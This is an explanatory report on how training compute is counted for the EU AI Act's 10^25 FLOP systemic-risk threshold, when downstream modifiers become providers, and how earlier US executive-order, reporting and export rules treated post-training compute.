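The self-taught Go program AlphaGo Zero is the study's example of generation that should count. The moves that its search produced became the training examples for the next version of its network. These examples were tailored to what the network could do at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different one. The search therefore counts. Since it took 540 times as much compute as the updates, leaving it out would have removed nearly the whole total. (AlphaGo Zero is not a general-purpose model, so the EU threshold would not apply to it in any case.)

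The other, harder case is Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model more likely to give the better of two answers. The developers collected prompts and had Tülu and other models answer them. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers, and the developers used the grades to pair more useful answers with less useful ones. A frozen copy of Tülu, called the reference model, then calculated its probability of producing each answer. During training, the program compared these probabilities with those of the model being trained and updated that model's parameters.

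Erben and colleagues exclude the prompts, answers, grades and pairs, because anyone could use them to train another model. The reference model's probabilities are useful only for this one, so the 2 operations per parameter and token that they take should count, along with 6 for the updates. With 405 billion parameters and about 150 million tokens, that makes

8 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^8) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP.

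Pre-training took roughly 80,000 times as much compute, but the method still raised the model's average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. Under the Commission's rules, the total would also include the compute used to generate the answers if the developers kept those answers private. GPT-4o's grading would raise the same doubt as a reward model, and only OpenAI could say how much compute the grading took.

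Reward models are easier to classify with the same two questions than with the annex. A frozen reward model's scores during training depend on what the current model has just written, so the compute used to run the reward model counts, but the compute used to train it doesn't. If two models train together and each influences the other, the study would count the training of both. A value function that learns alongside the main model seems to fit that description, but the Commission expressly exempts it. If the value function in the earlier example were as large as the main model and trained on the same rollouts, its updates would take another 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

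The main disagreement is over synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would exclude all reusable synthetic data, public or private. They argue that it resembles text written by people, that auditors can't easily tell which model produced it, and that a company that generates its own data shouldn't be worse off than one that buys it. They acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation as counting, which is a serious problem for their position as a reading of the Act. The Commission follows the recital and excludes only public synthetic data.

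Reusability is also a weak test for language models. A Go position may be of little use to another network, but correct rollouts can be very valuable to a different model. Phi-4-reasoning and NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, for example, both learned from reasoning text that other companies' models had written. The result of the study's test also depends on when the rollouts are generated. Rollouts that a model produces between updates count. But if the developer generates them all in advance, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the same model on them, they look like a reusable dataset and don't count. The Commission would count both if the data stays private, which seems right because the two methods are so similar.

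Erben and colleagues would also let providers leave out smaller items, an allowance the Commission's guidelines do not include. Operations that together make up less than 20% of the total would need no detailed tracking and would count toward the threshold only if the regulator asked for them. In the example with 1.4 trillion rollout tokens, reinforcement learning takes 1.12 × 10^24 FLOP, or 11% of the total, so the provider could normally ignore it and stay at 9.0 × 10^24. In general, a stage could reach a quarter of pre-training compute before the provider had to track it. The study derives the 20% from the typical error in compute estimates. But those errors can go in either direction, while leaving out a known stage always makes the total too low.

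Erben and colleagues distinguish two cases of combined models. When a developer merges models that share a base, the base counts once and the separate training of each model is added. When a developer builds a new mixture-of-experts model from existing models, only the largest of them counts. Three models of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each would then count as 4 × 10^24, whereas the Commission's rule on reused parameters gives 1.2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues doubt that combining models creates many new abilities, but they admit that their rule would let a developer hide compute by dividing it among several models.

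| Computation | Commission guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates | Count | Count |
| Generating rollouts | Counts, at least if they stay private | Counts |
| Generating other private synthetic data | Counts, with discarded samples | Doesn't count if reusable |
| Generating public synthetic data | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if reusable |
| Training a frozen reward model | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
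| Running it on rollouts | Unclear; probably counts | Counts |
| Failed experiments | Don't count | Don't count |
| Existing models used as parts of a new one | All count | Only the largest counts |
| Stages below 20% of the total | Count | Count only if the regulator asks |

### Training after release

The European Commission counts training after deployment as well as before it, although Recital 111 refers to activities "prior to deployment". It considers a model's lifecycle to start with the large pre-training run and to include all of the provider's later development of the model, before or after release. Different rules apply when another company makes the changes. A provider whose first estimate is below the threshold should keep monitoring its compute throughout the lifecycle.

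Suppose the provider of the 100-billion-parameter model releases it right after pre-training, at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and does the reinforcement learning six months later. On the Commission's reading, the reinforcement learning raises the total to 1.01 × 10^25, and the model moves into the stricter class while customers are already using it. If the count ended at deployment, the total would stay at 9.0 × 10^24.

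A provider could reasonably argue for the first reading. The recital is the legislature's only explanation of the total, and the Commission can't amend the Act through guidelines. The words "prior to deployment" also seem to have no purpose if training after deployment counts.

The Commission's reading is stronger, however. The recital lists what the total includes without ruling out anything else, and Article 51(2) has no cut-off date. Under Recital 114, providers should address systemic risks along the model's entire lifecycle, which would make little sense if the model's classification depended only on what happened before release. A cut-off would also encourage companies to release models early and finish training them afterwards. The disputed words still have a purpose on this reading, because they exclude the enormous amount of computation used to serve users.

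But serving and training overlap if a provider later trains on its model's conversations with users. The model's replies then become private synthetic data, and the annex would seem to require counting the forward passes that produced them. However, the recital covers activities intended to improve the model, and the provider ran those passes to serve customers. That is a good reason to leave them out, but the guidelines don't discuss the case.

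The guidelines also don't make clear how to count several variants of one model. Suppose a provider makes a programming version and a medical version from the same base of 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 6 × 10^23 on each. Each version totals 9.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, but the base and both stages together total 1.02 × 10^25, which is above it. The lifecycle rule treats both versions as development of one model, which suggests adding everything up. But the annex counts compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the programming stage contributed nothing to the medical version, so separate totals seem more sensible.

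The same rule gives providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The extension covers these models throughout their lifecycle, including later updates. A new large pre-training run starts a new model, with a new compute total and without the extension.

### Contesting the presumption, and designation below the threshold

A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can argue in its notification to the European Commission that the model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if the model isn't finished. The Commission will also consider how far the total exceeds the threshold.

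The Commission doesn't treat high-impact capabilities as a fixed level, because the most advanced models keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about fifty times the threshold compute to train, so the provider of a model at 1.01 × 10^25 operations could plausibly argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced. The provider could not get the model out of the systemic-risk class by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of meeting the duties for these models, and a model that needs them still poses systemic risks.

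Contesting the classification doesn't suspend those duties. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision, but it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Another large round of reinforcement learning could be such a change, particularly if the provider had based its case on the model's weak benchmark results.

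The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can also designate models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A model with a modest base and unusually effective post-training is an obvious candidate. After such a designation, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and it needs new reasons.

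The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. The threshold is still 10^25 operations. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

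For now, the AI Office seems to prefer discussion to formal decisions. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office says in a set of questions and answers that it has relied mainly on technical talks with companies and expects these to intensify after August 2026. It would use its formal powers when talks are not enough.

An unofficial website reported designations under the AI Act in May 2026, but no Commission source confirms them. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act because of its number of users in the EU, not its training compute (Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*).

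## When does a company that modifies another's model take on EU obligations?

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after pre-training as further development of the same model. According to recital 97 of the AI Act, general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but no article of the Act sets out when an outside company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the result.

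The Act is more specific about AI systems, the products that companies build from models. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), if a change makes a system high-risk, whoever made the change may become its new provider. The rules for high-risk systems also use the concept of "substantial modification", which depends partly on the system's intended purpose. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) points out that this concept doesn't carry over to general-purpose models because they have no intended purpose. The Commission therefore wrote a separate test for models in its guidelines.

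### The one-third criterion

A downstream modifier is anyone, other than the original provider or someone acting for it, who changes an existing model. The European Commission considers a downstream modifier to be the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Both compute figures are cumulative totals for models with systemic risk, but for other models they cover only computation that directly contributes to parameter updates.

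The one-third criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could find a significant change below it, or none above it. The Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer, stating that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that used 20% would not be a provider under the FAQ, but the Commission bases enforcement on the guidelines, which call for a case-by-case assessment. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, criticises "significant change" as unspecific.

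A company that modifies a model counts as a provider only if it also places the model on the EU market. Under recital 97, a company that retrains a model purely for internal use has no provider duties, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. This exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

The Commission chose a share of the original compute because the same modification costs more on a larger model. With the estimate C ≈ 6PD for both the original training and the modification, the number of parameters P cancels out:

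modification compute / original compute = 6PD′ / 6PD = D′ / D,

where D is the number of tokens in the original training and D′ the number in the modification. One third of the compute therefore means one third of the tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier becomes a provider above 5 trillion, whether the model has 10 billion parameters or 100 billion. With a fixed line of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the modifier of the larger model would reach it after 5 trillion tokens and the modifier of the smaller one only after 50 trillion.

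This treats models of different sizes equally, but not models trained on different amounts of data. Two of the small models in the Commission's annex were trained on 3.3 trillion and 36 trillion tokens, so a modifier would reach one third after 1.1 trillion tokens for the first and 12 trillion for the second. It's hard to see why the same new data should make a company the provider of one model and not the other, although a model already trained on more text may change less when trained on the same amount of new text.

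The training method also affects how much data a modifier can use before reaching one third of the original training compute. Low-rank adaptation, a common form of fine-tuning, freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. Frozen parameters take about 4 operations per token instead of 6, so the modifier could use half as many tokens as the original training. If the modifier uses reinforcement learning on a model with systemic risk, the compute for generating rollouts also counts. At 8 operations per parameter per token, the modifier would reach one third with a quarter as many tokens as the original training.

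### When the modifier doesn't know the original compute

Many providers don't publish their training compute. If a modifier can't be expected to know the original model's figure and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the one-third criterion with a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

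These fallbacks are usually stricter than the normal rule because they assume that the original model only just reached the threshold for its class. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a modifier that knows this can use up to 10^25 FLOP, while one that doesn't can use only a third as much. The difference is much larger when the original is just below the systemic-risk threshold. If it took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a modifier that knows the figure can use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, while one that doesn't can use only 3.3 × 10^22, about a ninetieth as much.

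Modifiers therefore have a strong incentive to find out or estimate the original model's training compute. An open-weight model's parameter count is public, so a rough estimate requires only the number of training tokens. A modifier could also ask for the licence agreement to include the compute total. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) advises original providers to consider what their licences should require about modifications, including sharing performance information.

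If the Commission changed the 10^25 threshold, the fallback for models with systemic risk would also change, while the normal one-third criterion would stay the same. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

### What the modifier then has to do

If the original model has no systemic risk, recital 109 limits the new provider's obligations to the modification or fine-tuning. The new provider has to document its changes, including new sources of training data, for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. If it is established outside the EU, it must appoint a representative in the EU.

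A modifier that releases its version under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to provide the documentation or appoint the representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the summary. This exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A modifier can't use it if the original licence obliges it to pass on a ban on commercial use or a rule that very large users need separate permission.

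The duties are much heavier if the original is a model with systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. The modifier has to evaluate the whole model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The modifier must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion, or of learning that it will, and report its compute to two significant figures. These duties apply even if the model has an open-source licence. The Commission justifies them by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk.

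*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine for a provider at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Under the guidelines, the higher of the two applies, which could ruin a small company that misjudged its share.

The original provider remains responsible for the version it released. Lawyers differ on whether the modified version is legally a new model. Technology's Legal Edge calls it one, while Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) notes that the Commission seems to avoid expressly doing so. The answer affects whether a company that becomes a provider by modifying a model from before 2 August 2025 can use the extension to August 2027. It probably can't, because the Commission includes only the original provider's own development in a model's lifecycle.

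The law firm Simmons & Simmons objects to this result in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*. It warns that people could sue the modifier over a non-compliant model while the original was still protected, and that this would discourage companies from building on existing models. The objection is fair for modifiers whose documentation depends on information that the original provider doesn't yet have to supply. It is weaker for the modifier's own training data, which the modifier can document without help.

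### Fine-tuning through a provider's interface

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its parameters. The customer uploads examples through a programming interface, the provider's computers do the training, and the customer can then send requests to its own version. Both companies contribute to the modification, so it isn't obvious which one counts as the modifier.

In a footnote, the Commission leaves the question of whether the provider or the customer is the modifier to case-by-case assessment, and says control of the model's weights may be an important factor. Usually the provider hosts the fine-tuned model and has that control, since it stores the modified weights and can delete them or refuse to run them. If the provider counts as the modifier, the fine-tuning is part of its own model's lifecycle, and the customer takes on no duties as a provider, even if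 the training was extensive. A customer that downloads an open-weight model and trains it on rented chips controls the weights and is clearly a downstream modifier.

A customer could arguably count as a provider even when the original provider keeps the parameters. Under Article 3 of the Act, a provider can be someone who has a model developed and markets it under their own name. A customer that chooses the data, pays for the training and sells the result as its own could meet that definition. The AI Office's questions and answers support looking beyond technical control. In them, the European Commission accepts that the company that trains a model may not be the one in charge of its development, and that contracts can help show under whose authority the training took place.

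### An original of 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose an open-weight model with systemic risk took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A company that retrains and sells it becomes the provider if the retraining takes more than 10^25 FLOP. That much compute would cost at least $7 million on Heim and Koessler's optimistic assumptions, and would be enough to train a model from scratch up to the systemic-risk threshold.

If the company uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 30% of the original model's training compute, it doesn't meet the criterion, although the model it sells took a total of 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The original provider still has to assess the systemic risks of its own model, presumably including the foreseeable ways others might modify it. But it doesn't control this modification and may not know about it.

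A modifier can also use more compute when the original model took more to train. If an open-weight model had taken 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, a modifier could use 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, sixteen times the systemic-risk threshold, without meeting the criterion. The Commission's reasoning about data explains why such a modification would take more compute than the same modification to a smaller model, but it gives less reason to think that the extra training would leave the systemic risk much the same.

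### An original of 8 × 10^24 FLOP

The second case is harder. The original took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, so it falls below the systemic-risk threshold. Another company trains it with 2.5 × 10^24 more and puts the result on the market:

(8 × 10^24) + (2.5 × 10^24) = 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP.

The total is above 10^25 FLOP, but the modification used only 31% as much compute as the original training, so the company that did it doesn't meet the one-third criterion. The original provider isn't responsible for the new total either, because the other company's training isn't part of the original model's lifecycle. If the Commission follows the criterion, neither company has to notify it about the modified model or assess the model's systemic risks.

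The problem arises for any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because a modifier can take the total over 10^25 by adding less than a third of the original compute. The lower bound is 7.5 × 10^24 because adding a third to it gives exactly 10^25. If the original is below that, a modification that takes the total over the threshold must exceed one third, provided all the new compute goes into parameter updates.

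There is still a good legal argument that the modifier is responsible. Article 51(2) bases the presumption on the cumulative compute used to train a model, and under the Commission's annex, the total for a model built from existing parameters includes the compute that produced them. The modified model therefore exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The modifier developed it and sells it under its own name, which arguably makes it the provider under Article 3, and non-binding guidelines can't change that article. The counterargument is that a modification too small to make someone a provider doesn't create a separate model, so there is only the original model, with its total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

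The Commission has a simpler way to apply the obligations to the modifier. Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could decide that this modification significantly changed the model's systemic risk, citing the crossing of 10^25 as evidence. It could also designate the model as having systemic risk, but would still have to decide who the provider is. A company in this position would be wise to contact the AI Office before release.

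Small errors in the estimates could also reverse the result. If the original model actually took 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 8 × 10^24, the modification would be 34% of the original compute and the company would be a provider. The Commission accepts a 30% error in compute estimates, far more than this difference of about 8%. If the company could not estimate the original compute at all, it would also be a provider, because its 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP is about 75 times the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

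A slightly larger modification of 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 35% of the original model's training compute, makes the company a provider under the normal criterion. The guidelines' section on when modifiers take on systemic-risk duties covers only changes to models that already have systemic risk. But the company would probably take on those duties anyway, because its model's total compute of 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the threshold in Article 51(2).

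### Several modifications in a row

Developers often build on models that others have already modified. The guidelines don't explain how to count in that case.

If one company modifies a model twice, the compute used for both modifications should probably be added together. For example, if the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, two modifications of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP each add up to 40% of the original compute, though each is only 20%. If each modification counted separately, a company could avoid the criterion by dividing its training into stages. The Commission adds up the stages of an original provider's training, and there's no good reason to treat a modifier's stages differently.

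Successive modifications by different companies are harder to assess. Suppose the original model takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and three companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the version they receive. The total rises to 6.5 × 10^24, then about 8.5 × 10^24, and finally about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If each company compares the compute it added with the total for the version it started from, none of them meets the criterion, although the final model has used more than twice the original compute and is over the systemic-risk threshold.

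"Original model" could also mean the last version that had a legal provider. The second company then becomes a provider, because its 1.95 × 10^24 is 39% of the first 5 × 10^24. This reading fits the guidelines somewhat better, since they contrast the modifier with the "original provider". But the third company can measure from the second company's model, so its share is 30% again and it crosses the threshold without becoming a provider.

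### How the rule changed from the draft

The European Commission's April 2025 *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed fixed compute thresholds that would have covered many more modifiers. A modifier would have taken on ordinary duties above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the draft's 10^22 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models. If the original model posed systemic risk, the heavier duties would have started at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

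Under the draft, a modifier would also have taken on systemic-risk duties once the combined compute of the original model and the modification exceeded 10^25, if the original had no systemic risk and the modifier knew or should have known the original's compute. This would have covered the case of 8 × 10^24 plus 2.5 × 10^24. The Commission's reason was that nobody would otherwise have assessed the systemic risks of such a model, since the original provider had no duty to. That reason is still sound, and the Commission doesn't explain in the final guidelines why it dropped the rule.

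| Situation | Draft, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original of 2 × 10^23 FLOP | Ordinary duties above 3 × 10^21 | Ordinary duties above 6.7 × 10^22 |
| Original of 8 × 10^24 | Ordinary duties above 3 × 10^21; systemic-risk duties above 2 × 10^24 | Ordinary and probably systemic-risk duties above 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Original of 3 × 10^25 | Ordinary duties above 3 × 10^21; systemic-risk duties above 3 × 10^24 | Both above 10^25 |
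| Further training by the original provider | Can create a new model above the same fixed amounts | Always the same model |

The fixed amounts would also have caused problems. NVIDIA used roughly 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 405B, about thirty times the draft's lower limit. It would have needed to document its changes and summarise its data, which a company of that size can easily do. But a small company modifying a large model could have reached the same limit with a few billion tokens.

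The final guidelines are more lenient towards original providers too, as the last row of the table shows. Under the draft, a provider's own later training could create a new model if it used more than a third of the relevant threshold. The final guidelines apply the one-third criterion only when someone else modifies the model. The Commission explains in the April 2026 version of the AI Office's questions and answers that developers constantly make small changes and sometimes larger ones, and that it is currently hard to say which are important enough to create a new model. Treating all versions from one pre-training run as the same model gives providers certainty. A provider can therefore sell a release under a new name that is legally still the old model, and the transitional period until August 2027 may apply to it.

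The explanation is reasonable, but the boundary is just as hard to define when an outside company makes the changes, and the Commission still set one for that case. An original provider can double its model's training compute without creating a new model, while an outside company becomes the provider of its version after adding 34%. This difference makes sense for deciding who is responsible, since the original provider already has duties and the outside company doesn't, but it makes less sense as a judgement about how much a model has changed.

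### Measuring changes in behaviour

In a study for the same Joint Research Centre collection as Erben and colleagues' study, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose deciding whether a modified model is new by how differently it behaves from the original. They describe two ways to measure this difference.

Their preferred method compares capability profiles. Testers estimate the level of the original and the modified model in four broad cognitive areas, then add up the differences:

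d = |o₁ − m₁| + |o₂ − m₂| + |o₃ − m₃| + |o₄ − m₄|,

where o is the original's level in each area and m the modified model's. If the original has levels 5, 4, 4 and 3, and the modified model 5, 5, 4 and 3, the distance is 1. A second modification that raises the levels to 5, 6, 4 and 4 adds 2, and the distance from the original to the final model is 3. The distances add up in this way as long as later changes don't reverse earlier ones, which would help with successive modifications by different companies. If a later company undoes an earlier change, the distance falls, whereas compute can only accumulate.

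The other method compares the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. It takes the observed agreement between them and corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If observed agreement is 0.8 and expected agreement is 0.5, κ is 0.6. A κ of 1 means the models always agree with full confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than two independent models would. This method can detect changes in a narrow subject that a broad profile misses, but the result depends heavily on which questions are chosen. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their range of tasks.

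They leave the threshold for both methods to policymakers. They also discuss using compute as a cheaper substitute for testing, but conclude that experiments are needed to show how well compute predicts changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning methods differ in how much change they produce per operation, and adding a skill is much harder than removing one. The Commission says its own criterion is based on an "expectation" that a modification of this size will produce a significant change, and cites no such experiments.

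Behaviour is clearly a closer measure than compute of what the legal test concerns, which is generality, capabilities and systemic risk. But a company can calculate a compute share before it starts training. It can measure a change in behaviour only after training, and only if it can run the same tests on the original model. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect testing to be moderately burdensome. Their capability profiles could also miss some dangerous changes, such as when a modifier trains a model to stop refusing harmful requests without making it more capable. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, but leave this for later work.

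The compute share is therefore the more practical first check. Behavioural tests would be most useful where the share is unreliable, such as when a modification with a 31% share takes a model over the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission could use the tests this way without changing its guidelines, because the compute criterion is already only indicative.

### Is one third too high or too low?

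Developers of open models mainly risk being treated like a large AI company after modifying one of those companies' models. If a volunteer group modified a model with systemic risk using more than a third of its original training compute, the group would have to evaluate the entire model and secure it against theft, even if the original's parameters were already on the internet. The fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP is a more immediate concern, since it penalises modifiers when the original provider withholds its compute figure. The Commission responds that the high threshold spares "the vast majority of developers", and that most of those it does cover only have to document their own changes.

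From a safety perspective, one third looks too high, because small amounts of training can change a model substantially. In the school mathematics example from Erben and colleagues, about 2% of the original compute produced a large improvement. Removing safeguards also probably takes much less training than adding abilities. The Commission can respond that the legal test is whether the change is significant, and that compute is only an indicator of this. It can add that the original provider of a model with systemic risk has to consider small, foreseeable modifications in its own risk assessment. That answer is fairly convincing for those models, but it doesn't cover a model just below 10^25, whose provider never had to make such an assessment.

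The Commission calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and expects few modifications to meet it at present. Neither the guidelines nor the AI Office's questions and answers name a company whose modification has met it. Most known modifications used far too little compute. NVIDIA's project, for example, would have needed more than a hundred times as much.

Cursor is the most likely exception. It says that post-training its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pre-training the base model. If the base came from another developer, Cursor exceeded the one-third criterion by a wide margin. Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Whether that modification meets the criterion depends on how much compute each company used. For a model without systemic risk, it also depends on how much of Cursor's compute went into parameter updates rather than generating rollouts.

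## What did United States federal rules count?

Between October 2023 and January 2025, the Biden administration used a threshold of 10^26 operations in an executive order, a proposed reporting rule and an export control. The three differ on whether post-training compute counts, and on whether a company that modifies a model has to include the original developer's compute. None is in effect today, but bills in Congress use the same number and some of the same wording.

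Suppose Company A pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes its parameters. It then uses 4 × 10^25 more operations on reinforcement learning to make a better version, which it keeps private. Company B downloads the published parameters, trains the model further with 4 × 10^25 operations, and also keeps the result private. Each private model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, but no single stage of training reached 10^26.

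### Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies had to report their training activities, who held the model's parameters, how those parameters were protected, and the results of red-team tests.

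The Secretary could set the technical conditions for reporting. Until then, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The order defined a floating-point operation in the same words as the EU's AI Act, but the Act doesn't count integer operations. This could matter for reinforcement learning, because a developer can generate rollouts mostly in 8-bit integer arithmetic to save time.

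The order doesn't define training and has no rule on whether later fine-tuning counts toward the total. The threshold applies to the quantity of compute used to train a model, and reinforcement learning is part of that training, which supports counting it. The drafters also had later training in mind when they included models that someone could easily modify. However, a separate provision about cloud companies makes a "training run" the thing to report, which suggests a single large run. Post-training at the time also used only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, so the drafters had little reason to address it. Counting later training seems to be the better reading, and under that reading Company A had to report.

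Company B's position is less clear. Its model arguably exceeded the threshold too, because the threshold applied to the compute used to train the model, not to each company's share. But by the same reasoning, if a company spent an afternoon fine-tuning an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the resulting model would also exceed it. The order set no minimum size for a modification and had no rule on whether the original developer's compute carried over.

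For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. Adding the training stages together could exempt a model from reporting. Suppose a developer trained a general model with 5 × 10^24 operations and then fine-tuned it on protein sequences with 2 × 10^23. Biological data accounts for only about 4% of the 5.2 × 10^24 total, so the model wasn't trained "primarily" on such data, and the total is far below the general threshold of 10^26. If the fine-tuning counts as a separate training run, it used only biological data and exceeded 10^23, so the developer has to report it.

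The order also required reports on any computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second and very fast internal connections. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. This requirement didn't depend on how a developer divided its compute between stages, so the government could learn of a company's capacity for large runs even if each run was below the threshold.

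President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### The proposed reporting rule of September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and surveys the defence industry, first collected the information through a mandatory survey in January 2024. It then published a proposed permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September.

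The proposed rule defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". It expressly included techniques used in fine-tuning and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. In that method, people compare a model's answers, and their preferences determine the scores that the model trains on. The list of techniques was open-ended, so reinforcement learning on maths problems whose answers a program can check would also have counted as training.

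It is less clear whether a company had to add its training stages together. The duty to report applied to anyone "conducting any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations". The proposed rule defined "training or training run" as a single term, so each stage in which the model learned was arguably a separate run. Pre-training at 8 × 10^25 and reinforcement learning at 4 × 10^25 would then have been two runs, both too small to report. However, the bureau presented its reporting condition as the one from the executive order, which concerned the compute used to train a model. Counting stages separately would also have let a company avoid the rule by dividing its training. These are good reasons for a different rule, but the proposed wording fits separate counting better, so Company A probably wouldn't have had to report.

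Under either reading, Company B almost certainly wouldn't have had to report. The trigger was a run that the company itself conducted, and Company B performed only 4 × 10^25 operations. The proposal had no provision for adding the original developer's total to Company B's.

It had no rule on generated data either. Rollouts probably counted, since generating them is part of how a model learns in reinforcement learning. Writing text for another model to train on fits the definition less well, because the model that writes it isn't learning.

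The rules clearly counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. The estimate C ≈ 6PD uses the same convention, so a developer that counted the pair as one operation would have reported half as much compute.

Reporting would have followed a quarterly schedule. By the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company had to notify the bureau by email of any run above the threshold that it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover:

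- training activities and the security around them
- ownership and protection of the model's parameters
- the results of red-team tests
- other information about safety, reliability or national security risks

For example, a company that planned in March to start a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations in August would have had to notify the bureau by 15 April. If the bureau's questions arrived on 1 May, the company's answers would have been due by 31 May, about two months before training started. This schedule fits reinforcement learning less well, because a developer may continue a run for as long as the model keeps improving. If a company planned a run of 9 × 10^25 operations and then extended it past 10^26, the bureau might have learned of it only from the next quarterly notice.

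After reporting once, a company also had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report, unless it started another large run. The bureau expected the thresholds for models and computing clusters to affect no more than 15 companies and estimated that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. It left biological models, which had a threshold of 10^23 operations, to a separate survey.

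The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and the bureau hadn't issued a final rule when Trump revoked the underlying order three months later. FR Tracker's page on the rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), still listed it as proposed in February 2026. The bureau had also relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry, so a later administration could probably revive the rule without a new statute.

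### The export control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January, went beyond reporting. It required a licence to send the weights, or parameters, of the most advanced closed models to any other country, with exceptions for some recipients that the bureau considered low-risk. Companies had until 15 May to comply. The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model from abroad through an app or a programming interface.

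The new export control list entry, 4E091, covered the parameters of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that the bureau considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

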